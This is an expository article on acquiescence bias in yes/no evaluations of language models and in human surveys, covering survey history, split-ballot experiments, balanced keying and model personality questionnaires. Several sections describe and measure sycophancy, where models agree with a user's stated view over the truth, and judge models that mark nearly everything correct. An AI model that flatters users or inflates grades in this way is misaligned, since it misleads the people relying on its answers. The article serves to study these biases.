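# Acquiescence bias and yes/no evaluations of language models

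## What a yes/no answer measures

Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement, or to answer yes to a question, regardless of its content. Survey researchers have studied it for about eighty years because many questionnaires ask people to agree or disagree, and a person who agrees with everything gets a score that looks like an opinion. The same problem arises when researchers ask language models large numbers of yes/no questions and turn the answers into scores for knowledge, moral views or safety. If a model favors one answer whatever the question, its score partly reflects that tendency.

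### Four kinds of question

A yes/no evaluation is a set of questions, each with two permitted answers, and a rule for turning the answers into a score. The meaning of the score depends on the kind of question.

Knowledge questions have a right answer. In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) tested twelve models partly on sums such as "Is 2 plus 4 equal to 6?", each paired with a version that has the wrong result. The score is the share of correct replies.

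An attitude question has no answer key. Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, gave eight models up to 105 short stories about people's conduct and asked, for instance, "Was what Finn did wrong?" Researchers doing such work usually count each yes as endorsement of the proposition and compare the totals across models or languages.

Some questions are about the model itself. Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, asked models "Is it true that you have subjective experiences?" and about fifty similar questions. These questions may have true answers, but nobody outside the model can look them up, so the researcher cannot mark the replies right or wrong.

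In the remaining case, the model answering yes or no is grading another model's responses. Developers often report the fraction it marks "correct" as the other model's accuracy. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) object to this practice in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, because any bias in the judge model then affects the other model's score.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, notes that safety evaluations ask whether an action is acceptable and that judge models return pass or fail. The paper argues that an audit that asks each question once may pass or fail a system for reasons that have nothing to do with its values.

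### How researchers read the answer

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one and adds it to the text. A researcher can therefore look for the answer in the generated text or in the probabilities the model computes.

Reading the text is the simpler method. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, told five models to answer with one word, and 99.4% of about 153,000 yes/no replies contained only that. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, gave 106 models a similar instruction and classified each reply by its first token. The software usually draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so the same question can get a yes one time and a no the next. Parikh therefore sampled each question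 four times. A model that declines to take sides but may write only "Yes" or "No" will probably write "No". Parikh could not tell such refusals from real denials, and so counted only the yes answers.

The other method uses the model's next-token probabilities instead of having it write an answer. Bhatt and Ivanova add up the probabilities for the variants of "Yes" and of "No" (with and without a leading space) and record the word with the larger total as the answer. Kaiser and Enderby report the probability of "Yes" itself. Suppose a model gives 0.56 to "Yes", 0.24 to "No" and the remaining 0.20 to other openings. Setting aside the other openings and dividing 0.56 by 0.80 gives a yes-probability of 0.70. If a small change of wording lowers that to 0.55, the recorded answer is still "Yes", but the probability has dropped by 15 percentage points.

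That advantage is smaller than it sounds. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) found that most models put nearly all their probability on one of the two words. This is called saturation, and when it occurs, a moderate bias does not visibly change the probabilities.

The first token of a reply can also be misleading. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes two ways this can happen. A reply may open with other words, as in "I believe the answer is A", so the first-token probabilities concern the word "I". Or the first token may only look like an answer, as in "A possible answer could be C", which starts with the letter A but gives C as the answer. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) lists two partial remedies, restricting the vocabulary to the permitted answers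 or supplying a fixed opening such as "My answer is" and reading the next token. Neither solves the problem for models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. For these models, *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) notes, the first-token probability does not measure the final answer.

Researchers often have no choice of method. *MORABLES* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5, Gemini Flash 2.0 and several reasoning models did not return token probabilities, while GPT-4o returned them only for the twenty most likely tokens. Where these probabilities were unavailable, the commonsense study asked the same question many times and used the frequency of "yes" as an estimate. It discarded replies that were neither yes nor no, typically ones that opened "As an AI model I cannot...", so its figures describe the model only when it answered yes or no.

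Even a clear "yes" needs interpreting. Huang and colleagues classified the same replies twice, once by applying a fixed rule to the opening word and once by having another model read the whole sentence that followed. The two readings disagreed in 3.3% of cases after a plain question but in 31.3% after a negative one ("Wasn't what Finn did wrong?"), because "yes" to a negative question can affirm either the proposition or its denial.

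### Acquiescence and what it resembles

Response bias is a systematic tendency to give one answer, or to favor one end of a rating scale, regardless of what the item asks. One kind is acquiescence, the tendency to agree. Braun cites an estimate that puts it at roughly ten percentage points in people. The opposite tendency, to disagree regardless of the item, also exists. In *Response biases*, a handbook chapter on questionnaires, Wetzel, Böhnke and Brown use "response bias" more broadly, to include distortions that occur only when the respondent has understood the item.

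In one of Braun's questions, the model gets the text of a contract clause, followed by "Is this clause valid?" and an instruction to answer "Yes" or "No". Suppose that the clause is void and that an unbiased model would answer "No". An acquiescent model answers "Yes" because it goes along with whatever the question proposes, so it would also answer "Yes" to "Is this clause void?" Several other tendencies could have produced the first "Yes".

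A word effect is a preference for the word "yes" or the word "no" itself. A model may favour "yes" without being inclined to agree, and on the plain question this gives the same answer as a tendency to agree. Braun's wording "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" separates the two, because agreeing that the clause is valid now requires a "No". Huang makes the general point that a preference for a token does not imply a tendency to agree with content.

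A position effect is a tendency to choose the option printed first or last. The instruction "Answer Yes or No" puts "Yes" first, and a model that favours the first option will pick it for that reason alone. Its answer changes if the instruction says "No or Yes" instead. The effect can arise just as well with other pairs of options, such as "Valid" and "Void".

Sycophancy is agreement with a view that the user has expressed or implied. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) described it as matching the user's beliefs over the truth, and *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) still defines it by the user's stated or implied beliefs. A sycophantic model calls the clause valid when the user has written "I'm sure this clause is fine", and void when the user has written the opposite. If the user has given no view, the model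 has only the clause to go on, but acquiescence can still affect its answer.

Parikh's experiment shows how to separate a habit of answering "yes" from agreement with the user's decision. Parikh used everyday choices between two defensible options, such as two names for a cat, and asked about both options in every pair. When the user announced a decision first ("I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?"), agreement rose by 24 points on average over the neutral question, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models. A constant habit of answering "yes" would have raised agreement equally for both questions, so it cannot explain the difference.

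Agreement with a user is not always sycophantic, because the user may be right. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) therefore counts only cases in which the model repeats a false claim even though it gives the correct answer under a neutral prompt. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) raises a harder problem. It found that models often shift toward an asserted answer whether or not the prompt presents it as the user's own belief. If the prompt quotes an unnamed commentator who thinks a clause is valid, and the model agrees, the word "sycophancy" fits poorly. "Acquiescence" fits no better, since the model is responding to a particular claim.

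Social desirability is the tendency to give the answer that makes a good impression. Wetzel and colleagues stress that it requires understanding the item, whereas acquiescence is mainly independent of what the item says. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, relate it to sycophancy: a sycophantic model follows one user's opinion, while a model with a social desirability bias follows broad social norms. If the void clause promised part of every fee to a children's hospital, a model drawn to the respectable answer might say that the clause is valid and deny that it is void. Those answers are consistent, so reversing the question would not expose the problem.

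The table sets these cases side by side for the void clause.

| Tendency | "Is this clause valid?" | "Is this clause void?" | A change that would restore the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | No | Yes | None needed |
| Acquiescence | Yes | Yes | Ask "valid or void?", so that the question proposes neither |
| Word effect toward "yes" | Yes | Yes | Replace "yes" and "no" with neutral letters |
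| Position effect toward the first option, "Yes" printed first | Yes | Yes | Print "No" first |
| Sycophancy, after the user has called the clause valid | Yes | No | Remove the user's opinion |
| Social desirability, where approval looks good | Yes | No | Remove the charitable promise |

Each of these cases isolates one tendency, but a real model can have several at once, and they can favor opposite answers. Huang observes that in an ordinary yes/no question, a single token combines the verdict, the answer word and the printed position, so one reply is not enough to tell which of them influenced the answer.

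### A respondent who always says yes

Consider a test of 100 yes/no questions, 70 of which have "yes" as the correct answer. The share of questions whose correct answer is "yes" is the test's base rate, here 70%. A respondent who answers "yes" to every question without reading it scores 70%.

If the two kinds of item count equally, the respondent who always says yes gets 100% of the yes items and 0% of the no items right, for an average of 50%, the same as tossing a coin. Someone who knows the subject moderately well might get 49 of the 70 yes items and 21 of the 30 no items right. That person has the same raw score, 70 out of 100, but still scores 70% when both kinds count equally.

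The same problem occurs, less severely, when a respondent has partial knowledge. A respondent who knows the answers to half the questions of each kind and says "yes" to the rest scores 85% on the test with 70 yes items, getting all of the yes items and half of the no items right. On a test with 30 yes items, the same respondent scores 65%.

A test designer can remove the score's dependence on the base rate. Bhatt and Ivanova use equal numbers of items whose correct answer is yes and items whose correct answer is no. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) pairs items with their negations, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 0 whatever the base rate. On the same benchmark, some models lean strongly toward yes and others strongly toward no. When a test has more items with one correct answer than the other, it inflates the scores of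 models that lean toward the more common answer.

Lee and colleagues note that if a judge model marks every response "correct", the model being judged will have a measured accuracy of 100%, whatever its true accuracy. Actual judges can come close to this. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), judges assessing feedback on faulty student programs accepted more than 96% of valid outputs but caught fewer than 25% of invalid ones.

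An attitude scale has no answer key that could reveal acquiescence. Suppose a questionnaire has ten statements in favour of stricter environmental rules, and each "yes" earns a point. All ten are forward-keyed, meaning that agreement counts toward the attitude. A respondent who always says yes gets ten out of ten and appears to be a firm supporter of regulation. If the ten statements had been against regulation, the same respondent would have appeared to be a firm opponent. For this reason, survey designers often mix in reverse-keyed statements, on which agreement counts against the attitude.

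Acquiescence bias can also affect a model's answers to questions about itself. If a model answers "yes" when asked whether it has subjective experiences, the answer might reflect something about how the model represents itself, or it might be the answer the model gives to most questions of that form. Kaiser and Enderby also asked the negated version ("Is it true that you do not have subjective experiences?"). A model that says yes indiscriminately would answer "yes" to this too, contradicting itself. Without such a comparison, a count of yes answers can't show whether the model answered from knowledge, conviction or habit.

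## Acquiescence in human surveys: the evidence and the explanations

### Response sets and the authoritarianism scale

Research on acquiescence began with classroom tests. *Acquiescence Bias*, a textbook chapter, starts its account of the concept in 1942, when the psychologist Lee Cronbach noticed that some people taking a true/false test chose "true" more often than others did. This habit loses students marks only on the false items, so those items are a better guide to what they know.

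In 1946 Cronbach described the general phenomenon, the response set. The encyclopedia entry *Response Sets* follows Cronbach in defining it as a habit or temporary disposition that makes a person answer differently than they would if the same content came in another form. Most later experiments on acquiescence use some version of the test this definition suggests, which is to keep the content, change the form and see whether the answers change. In a 1950 paper, Cronbach argued that response sets have the most influence when items are ambiguous or difficult, and recommended multiple-choice questions, which give the test-taker no statement to agree with.

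The issue became a dispute over the F scale, a questionnaire that Theodor Adorno and colleagues published in *The Authoritarian Personality* (1950) to measure susceptibility to fascist ideas. A typical item reads "Obedience and respect for authority are the most important virtues children should learn." Agreeing with any item raised the score, so a person who agreed with everything scored as an extreme authoritarian. Bernard Bass, in *Authoritarianism or Acquiescence?* (1955), wrote reversed versions of the items and gave both sets to the same people. Anyone who answers by content should reject the reversal of a statement they accept. Bass found that people did this much less than the scale's users had assumed, and concluded that a good part of what the scale measured was readiness to agree.

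Defenders of the scale replied that Bass's reversals were not real opposites. Richard Christie and colleagues argued this in *Is the F Scale Irreversible?* (1958). If a reversed item replaces obedience with independence, a parent who values both can sincerely agree with both statements. But the confound also appeared in survey data. Earlier researchers had found that less educated Americans were more authoritarian, and Angus Campbell and colleagues, in *The American Voter* (1960), attributed this finding to greater acquiescence among people with less schooling.

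Arthur Couch and Kenneth Keniston treated the tendency to agree as a personality trait rather than just a nuisance in questionnaires. In *Yeasayers and Naysayers* (1960), they averaged each person's agreement over several hundred items on mixed topics, then studied the people at both extremes with interviews and personality tests. They described yeasayers as impulsive and quick to accept whatever was put to them, and naysayers as guarded and controlled.

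### Rorer's critique and the replies to it

Leonard Rorer attacked the whole literature in *The Great Response-Style Myth* (1965). He argued in part, extending the objection about opposites, that a person who gives the same answer to a statement and its supposed reversal may be reporting a consistent opinion. Effortmark's *Book review* (2011) gives an example from a 1960 study by Gerhard Lenski and John Leggett, who had counted contradictory answers to two statements as acquiescence. One statement was that it was hardly fair to bring children into the world and the other was that children born today had a wonderful future, but someone with moderate expectations can reject both.

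Rorer also argued that if yeasaying were a trait, the people who agreed most on one questionnaire would agree most on others. Rorer found instead that measures of acquiescence from different tests were barely related. Jack Block's *The Challenge of Response Sets* (1965) supported this view. Block rebuilt the scales of the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a long true/false questionnaire used in clinics, so that "true" and "false" answers counted equally. The main dimensions of personality that others had attributed to acquiescence remained.

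Many psychologists were persuaded that acquiescence mattered little in psychological testing. Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, described this as the dominant view, though they thought Campbell's evidence might make social surveys a different case. However, *Psychology and Methodology of Response Styles* (1987), a review from the Educational Testing Service, still listed a tendency to acquiesce "when in doubt" among the response sets that researchers had identified empirically.

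Later data allow a more exact answer to Rorer. Krosnick (1999), in *Survey Research*, averaged the results of dozens of studies. The tendency to agree with a large, varied set of assertions has a reliability of 0.65, meaning that different items rank people in a fairly similar order. People's scores are also moderately stable, correlating at about 0.75 over one month and 0.67 over four months, but only 0.35 over four years. Across sets of items that measure different things, the correlations fall to 0.34 for agree/disagree questions, 0.37 for true/false questions and 0.16 for yes/no questions. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation that the sets have in common, roughly 12%, 14% and 3%. People do have some general disposition to agree, but most of the acquiescence a person shows on a given questionnaire has other causes.

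Acquiescence seems to be partly a temporary state. Krosnick cites evidence that people show more similar levels of acquiescence on two items when the items are closer together in the questionnaire.

Even a weak tendency to agree can distort research. In *True or False* (2024), students answered 162 items about social and emotional skills, and the researchers compared their scores with results on a standardized test of language and mathematics. Scales made only of reverse-keyed items predicted achievement almost twice as well as scales made only of forward-keyed ones. After a correction for acquiescence, the two kinds of scale gave more similar results. A likely reason is that weaker students agreed more, which raised their scores on the forward-keyed scales and hid a real difference, but lowered their scores on the reverse-keyed scales and exaggerated it. It is unclear how general this problem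 is. *Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity* examines the agree/disagree scales that political scientists use to measure populism, racism and similar dispositions. It accepts that the format can inflate endorsement, but finds the evidence less clear on how well the resulting scores predict other things.

Rorer's correlational argument also cannot rule out a tendency to agree that everyone shares equally. People's acquiescence scores would then not differ, so no correlation between questionnaires could reveal the tendency, but the percentages of people agreeing in opinion polls would still be too high. Researchers have to change the question to detect it.

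### Split ballots and the estimate of ten percent

In a split-ballot experiment, random halves of a sample get different forms of one question, so a large difference between their answers must come from the wording. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser ran many such experiments for *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). In the best-known one on acquiescence, some respondents were asked whether they agreed or disagreed that "individuals are more to blame than social conditions" for crime and lawlessness in the United States. Others were asked about the reverse statement, that social conditions are more to blame than individuals. Saris, Krosnick and Shaeffer (2005) explain in *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Construct-Specific Response Options* that, without acquiescence, the share agreeing with the first statement should not exceed the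 share disagreeing with the second. According to Kalton and Schuman, 59.6% agreed that individuals were more to blame, but only 43.2% disagreed that social conditions were.

The two figures differ by 16.4 points. If acquiescence adds the same amount to agreement with either statement, then it raised the first figure by 8.2 points and lowered the second by the same amount. The share who actually blamed individuals was then about 51.4%, which is close to an even split, rather than the clear majority in the first figure.

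Schuman and Presser also gave some respondents a forced choice, asking whether individuals or social conditions were more to blame. This form has no statement to agree with, so respondents cannot acquiesce, but the resulting figure is not necessarily the true one. Opinions cannot be checked against an outside record, and Kalton and Schuman warn that split ballots therefore show whether answers are consistent across forms, but usually not which form is best. Schuman and Presser called their chapter "The Acquiescence Quagmire", and Effortmark reports that they found the effects much less clear-cut than they had expected, and that much depended on the exact wording and on respondents' education.

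Krosnick pooled many experiments to estimate that acquiescence averages about 10%. Across ten studies, an average of 52% of people agreed with an assertion, while 42% disagreed with its opposite. In seven studies that compared answers to a statement and its reversal, 22% of people agreed with both and 10% disagreed with both. In eight studies, the share of people who agreed with an assertion was 14 points higher than the share who chose the same view in a forced-choice question.

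These comparisons do not all measure the same quantity. People who accept one statement and reject its opposite count equally towards "agrees with the first" and "disagrees with the second", so subtracting the second total from the first leaves the share who agree with both minus the share who disagree with both. The 10 points and the 12 points (22 minus 10) are two estimates of this gap. The forced-choice comparison measures how far a single agree/disagree question overstates agreement. If acquiescence shifts answers to both statements equally, that figure should be half the gap, or 5 to 6 points, but it was 14. Either those eight studies used more susceptible questions, or the forced-choice format also changes answers for other reasons. "About 10%" is a reasonable guide to the size of the effect, but not a correction to subtract from a particular poll result.

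Acquiescence also appears in the correlations between people's answers to contradictory statements. Ratings of pairs such as "I enjoy socializing" and "I don't enjoy socializing" should be strongly negatively correlated, but Krosnick found an average correlation of only −0.22 across more than forty studies. Acquiescence affects factual questions as well. People get yes/no and true/false items right more often when the correct answer is "yes" or "true", and when they say they are guessing, they guess "true" more often than "false". In some experiments, people are asked no question and have to guess which answer the experimenter is imagining. They guess "agree" much more often than "disagree".

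### Conspiracy beliefs and careless respondents

The bias matters most when few people hold a belief. Suppose that 2% of a population believe a rumor and that a tenth of the others would say "true" to anything. A true/false question would then show about 12% believing it, and five in six of those apparent believers would be acquiescing.

Hill and Roberts, in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions* (2023, corrected in 2025), looked for acquiescence bias in surveys of political rumors in the United States and China. They took questions from published research, added some of their own, and wrote a reversed version of each, making 53 pairs. For example, the reversed version of "Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump" inserted "DID NOT". Each respondent saw one version, chosen at random. In 52 of the 53 pairs, more people appeared to hold the belief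 when they could express it by agreeing with the statement than when they had to disagree.

Some of the gaps were large. When asked whether the FBI director had alerted Congress to new Clinton emails in October 2016, 64% agreed with the statement that he had, but only 22% expressed the same belief when that meant rejecting the reversed statement. The share who seemed to think that ordinary people sometimes need to be "a little violent" to get votes counted correctly was 24% with one wording and 12% with the other. The bias was similar when respondents were paid for correct answers. The gaps were generally larger in China, perhaps because many of the rumors were American and few respondents there had heard of them.

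A skeptic could object, as Christie had, that the reversed statements were not exact opposites. Hill and Roberts repeated the analysis on the 35 pairs they judged to be strictly equivalent, most of which differed by little more than a "not". The average bias was slightly larger in those pairs than in the rest, so loose reversals do not explain it. Misreading is harder to rule out. Saris and colleagues cite an experiment in which people judging simple statements about numbers made errors on 35% of those containing "not" and 2% of the affirmative ones. Overlooking a "not" would increase the measured bias for a report that most people believe and reduce it for a rumor that most people reject.

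In the American data, strong conservatives and strong liberals acquiesced more than people with weaker views. Seth Hill, interviewed for IGCC's *American Endorsement of Conspiracy Theories Is Smaller Than You Think*, found this surprising, since ideologues might be expected to have the firmest opinions and the least need to go along with a statement. Better-educated respondents also acquiesced more, according to a correction Hill and Roberts published. The article had reported the opposite, in line with *The American Voter*, because the survey company had entered the education of 14 respondents as −3105, a code for "none of the above", and the analysis treated it as a number. Removing those 14 respondents reversed the relationship.

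Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein, who found the error, also doubted the new result. In *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* (2026), they repeated the experiment on Lucid, the online platform used for the original American survey, and on a Bovitz panel with a better record for response quality.

| Survey | Respondents analyzed | Average gap between versions | Relation to education |
|---|---|---|---|
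| Original data, reanalyzed | 1,400 | 14.7 points | More acquiescence with more education |
| Replication on Lucid | 2,193 | 11.7 points | More acquiescence with more education |
| Replication on Bovitz | 3,036 | 4.9 points | None |

Cruz and colleagues conclude that the education effect came from inattentive and dishonest respondents, including people who falsely claimed a postgraduate degree. A weaker version of the pattern remained even among Lucid respondents who passed every attention check.

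Careless respondents must favor "true" to widen the gap, because someone who picks "true" or "false" at random endorses half the statements in either version. About two thirds of the effect on Lucid disappeared on the better panel, which suggests that a large part of the acquiescence in cheap online surveys comes from people who are hardly reading. The other 5 points remained on the better panel, where most people were reading the statements.

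### Why people agree

Some psychologists attribute acquiescence to personality, arguing that agreeable people avoid friction, even the slight friction of contradicting a questionnaire. If so, the same people should acquiesce on every questionnaire and give way to others elsewhere in life. The correlations between questionnaires support the first prediction only weakly. On the second, Krosnick reports that people who acquiesce are somewhat more sociable and cooperative than others, but that more studies failed to find a link with conformity or compliance than found one.

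Sociologists have instead explained acquiescence through the relation between the respondent and the person asking. An agree/disagree item can suggest that the researcher believes the statement, and Saris and colleagues describe how respondents who see themselves as lower in status may defer to that apparent expertise. This account predicts more acquiescence among people of low social status, but in the evidence Krosnick collected, as many studies failed to find this pattern as found it. The account also does not easily explain why people acquiesce more by telephone, since an interviewer in the same room should command more deference.

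Krosnick favors a third explanation, satisficing, which is the economist Herbert Simon's term for settling for a good enough answer instead of working out the best one. Answering a survey question carefully takes four steps: interpreting the question, searching memory, forming a judgment and fitting that judgment to the options on offer. In weak satisficing, the respondent takes every step but less thoroughly. People asked to assess a statement usually begin by looking for reasons it might be true, and someone who tires early stops before reaching the reasons against it. In strong satisficing, the respondent skips memory and judgment altogether and picks an answer that looks reasonable. "Agree" is an obvious choice because agreeing is polite. Strong satisficing therefore overlaps with the competing explanations, since it relies on politeness to explain why respondents choose "agree".

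The satisficing explanation predicts more acquiescence when the task is hard, when the respondent has less ability to do it, and when motivation is low. Much of the evidence fits: acquiescence is more common among people with more limited cognitive skills and those who dislike thinking, on difficult questions, after fatigue has set in, and when the researcher has encouraged guessing. Krosnick also explains the telephone result this way, arguing that people feel less accountable on the telephone and put in less work. Contrary to this explanation, people acquiesce no more on subjects they consider unimportant, or on which their feelings are weak or their opinions uncertain, although they should have the least reason to make an effort on those questions. The payments in Hill and Roberts's surveys are ambiguous evidence because they should have raised motivation but could not help respondents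 answer questions about events they had never heard of.

The remaining explanation builds on a proposal by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, following the philosopher Spinoza, that people cannot understand a statement without briefly accepting it, and that rejecting it is a separate, later step that takes effort. Eric Knowles and Christopher Condon applied this idea to questionnaires in 1999, in an experiment described in *Uncovering the Role of Foreign Language on Acquiescence* (Hu, Suitner and Navarrete, 2024). Participants saw fifty pairs of opposite personality traits, such as "extroverted" and "introverted", and answered "It's me" or "It's not me" to each trait. A perfectly consistent person would give each answer fifty times. When Knowles and Condon increased the mental load on participants while they decided, "It's me" became more frequent. Participants also took much longer to reject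 a trait than to accept one, as expected if rejection requires an extra step.

Hu and colleagues used a foreign language instead of the extra load. Native Italian speakers judged whether a hundred traits described them, in Italian or in English. In the first experiment, language made no significant difference to the answers, but the researchers had not recorded which English words participants knew. In the second experiment, they counted only familiar words, and participants chose "It's me" more often in English. The effect was small. If half the answers in English were "It's me", the reported odds ratio of 0.86 implies about 46% in Italian. A third experiment gave almost the same ratio, 0.85. The researchers describe this last effect as running the other way in one sentence of the results, but the ratio and the paper's discussion both match the second experiment. In all three experiments,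 participants took longer to reject a trait than to accept it, and the difference was greater in English.

These experiments show that acquiescence rises when thinking is harder, but they do not settle whether people believe a statement before they evaluate it. Weak satisficing predicts the same result, because a person under load has less capacity to go on to consider reasons against a statement. Krosnick cites Gilbert's work in support of satisficing. The slow rejections are better evidence for Gilbert's account, though a respondent who looks first for reasons to agree would also reach "no" later than "yes". The two accounts differ most clearly on motivated respondents. Under satisficing, a respondent who cares enough can avoid the bias by working harder, whereas on Gilbert's account even a diligent respondent accepts the statement first and needs spare capacity to reject it.

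### What each explanation presupposes

Explanations based on politeness or deference assume that respondents take the question as coming from someone whose approval or authority matters to them, even if that person is only an imagined researcher behind a printed form. Satisficing explanations assume that respondents want to limit their effort and can choose to do so. Gilbert's account also assumes limited capacity, but adds the claim that accepting a statement is part of understanding it.

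*Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2025) raises another possibility, that children, and perhaps adults, answer "yes" because it is the more common answer in the language they hear. This would require only a learner that picks up on how often each answer occurs, not a wish to please or fatigue. Bhatt and Ivanova reasoned that language models are such learners, so if this habit explained the human bias, models should lean toward "yes" too. They tested sixteen models from four families. Without example questions in the prompt, all four families leaned toward "yes" on questions about the properties of things, but three leaned toward "no" on questions about short described situations. From this inconsistency, they inferred that the human bias is primarily social.

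That conclusion goes further than the result supports. The text a model learns from differs from the speech a child hears, and a habit learned from language could easily vary with the subject and the wording, as the models' answers did. Even if the experiment ruled out such a habit in people, limited effort and social pressure would both remain possible explanations, and the human studies provide better evidence for limited effort than for social pressure.

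## Balanced item keying: separating a trait from a tendency to agree

A researcher can estimate acquiescence and remove it from a score without knowing what causes it. The usual method is balanced keying, which uses equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. A tendency to agree raises a person's answers to both kinds of item, whereas the trait being measured raises answers to forward-keyed items and lowers answers to reverse-keyed ones.

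### The response model

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, write this idea as an equation for a single answer:

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

The answer on the rating scale is x, and m is the midpoint of the scale, which is 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. The respondent's level of the trait, on the same scale, is θ (theta). The keying, k, is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The response bias, b, is the amount by which the respondent shifts every answer up or down, whatever the item says. It is positive for a tendency to agree and negative for a tendency to disagree. Finally, ε (epsilon) is noise that affects only one answer.

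For a forward-keyed item, the equation reduces to θ + b + ε. For a reverse-keyed item, it becomes 2m − θ + b + ε. Averaging over many items of each kind makes the noise roughly cancel, which leaves two simple expressions for the forward mean F and the reverse mean R:

F = θ + b

R = 2m − θ + b

Subtracting R from F cancels the bias, so the trait is m + (F − R)/2. Adding them cancels the trait, so the bias is (F + R)/2 − m.

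Suppose someone's answers to an anxiety questionnaire average 4.2 on forward-keyed items such as "I worry about things" and 3.8 on reverse-keyed items such as "I keep my cool". Half the difference is 0.2, which puts the trait at 3.2, barely above the midpoint of 3. Half the sum is 4.0, which is 1.0 above the midpoint, so the bias is +1.0. This person tends to agree with items keyed in either direction but is not especially anxious.

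The usual scoring of a balanced questionnaire gives the same trait estimate. The researcher subtracts each reverse-keyed answer from 6, which turns 3.8 into 2.2, and then averages 2.2 with 4.2 to get 3.2. The same person would score 4.2 and look very anxious if the questionnaire had only forward-keyed items, but would score 2.2 and look calm if it had only reverse-keyed ones. The two scores differ by twice the bias.

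Many questionnaires include some reverse-keyed items but too few to cancel the bias. If p is the share of items that are reverse-keyed, the average score is θ + (1 − 2p)b. With three reverse-keyed items out of ten, 40% of the bias remains, and the person in the example scores 3.6.

The equation also assumes that the bias adds the same amount to every answer, which cannot hold near the ends of the scale. A respondent with a trait level of 4.5 and a bias of +1 should have a forward mean of 5.5, but the highest possible answer is 5. Their reverse mean is 2.5. The formulas then give a trait of 4.25 and a bias of +0.75, both too low. Someone who answers 5 to every item gets a trait estimate of 3, but their answers contain no information about the trait, so the estimate is not evidence that their level is average.

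### What the correlation between forward and reverse means shows

With many respondents, a researcher can also test whether their answers differ mainly because of the trait or because of bias by correlating the forward means with the reverse means across respondents. If the respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with high forward means will have low reverse means, and the correlation will be negative. If they differ mainly in bias, those who agree more with the forward-keyed items will also agree more with the reverse-keyed ones, and the correlation will be positive.

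The size of the correlation between the two means also shows how much of their variation comes from bias. If trait and bias are independent, the covariance of the means is the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait, and each mean has a variance equal to the sum of those two variances. Dividing the covariance by this sum gives the correlation ρ (rho), so the share of the variation that comes from bias is (1 + ρ)/2. This share is zero when ρ is −1, a half when ρ is 0, and one when ρ is +1.

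Like Rorer's correlations between questionnaires, this share cannot be used to detect a bias that all respondents have to the same degree. Such a bias would still appear in the estimate of b for each respondent.

### Fifty-six models on questionnaires written for people

Meyer and colleagues applied this analysis to 56 language models trained to follow instructions, treating each model as one respondent. Forty-six were open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The other ten were proprietary, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini. The researchers presented each item in its original wording in a new conversation and told the model to reply only with one of the permitted answers.

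The personality questionnaire was the IPIP-NEO-300, whose 300 items measure the Big Five traits with nearly balanced keying. Another battery supplied 24 measures of risk preference, some questionnaires and others tasks such as choosing between lotteries. Together they made 29 instruments, with each trait or facet counted separately. For comparison, the researchers used existing answers to the personality questionnaire from 20,993 people and to the risk battery from 1,507 people.

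Keying applies to tasks as well as statements. If the riskier lottery is sometimes option A and sometimes option B, a respondent who likes risk will choose whichever letter marks the riskier lottery, while one who is drawn to the letter B, or to the option in second place, will keep choosing B.

On the personality questionnaire, the correlations between forward and reverse means had opposite signs in people and models:

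| Trait | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | −.73 | +.73 |
| Conscientiousness | −.74 | +.64 |
| Extraversion | −.75 | +.81 |
| Agreeableness | −.69 | +.61 |
| Neuroticism | −.82 | +.68 |

By the formula above, bias accounts for 9–16% of the variation between people and 81–90% of the variation between models. Noise pulls correlations toward zero, so the true difference is probably slightly larger. The models' share is high because their biases varied widely while their trait estimates clustered near the midpoint.

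Five of the models answered every personality item with the same number. Leaving them out lowered the correlations to between +.55 and +.74 but did not change their signs.

These percentages (81–90%) describe how the 56 models differ from one another, not how much of any one model's score is bias. Most of the 56 are open-weight models, which had larger biases. Meyer and colleagues also scored each model separately on forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, using the instruments that had both. The average absolute bias was 0.48 for open-weight models and 0.23 for proprietary ones, compared with 0.09 for the average human profile. Individual models ranged from 0.15 to 0.99. The bias was also larger on the risk instruments than on the personality questionnaire, perhaps because the training data contain more about personality tests.

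### Why a biased respondent looks reliable

Psychologists often check a questionnaire's internal consistency, or how strongly the answers to its items correlate after recoding. They take high consistency as a sign that the items measure one trait. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' answers looked very consistent. The correlation between items averaged 0.61, and Cronbach's alpha, a standard index of consistency with a maximum of 1, was between 0.85 and 0.96. On balanced instruments, the average correlation fell to about zero, and alpha went as low as −0.52 on one task.

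Across the 29 instruments, the share of reverse-keyed items correlated with apparent consistency at −.95 for models and −.41 for people. People were less consistent than models on one-sided instruments and much more consistent on balanced ones, as expected if people's answers depend mainly on content.

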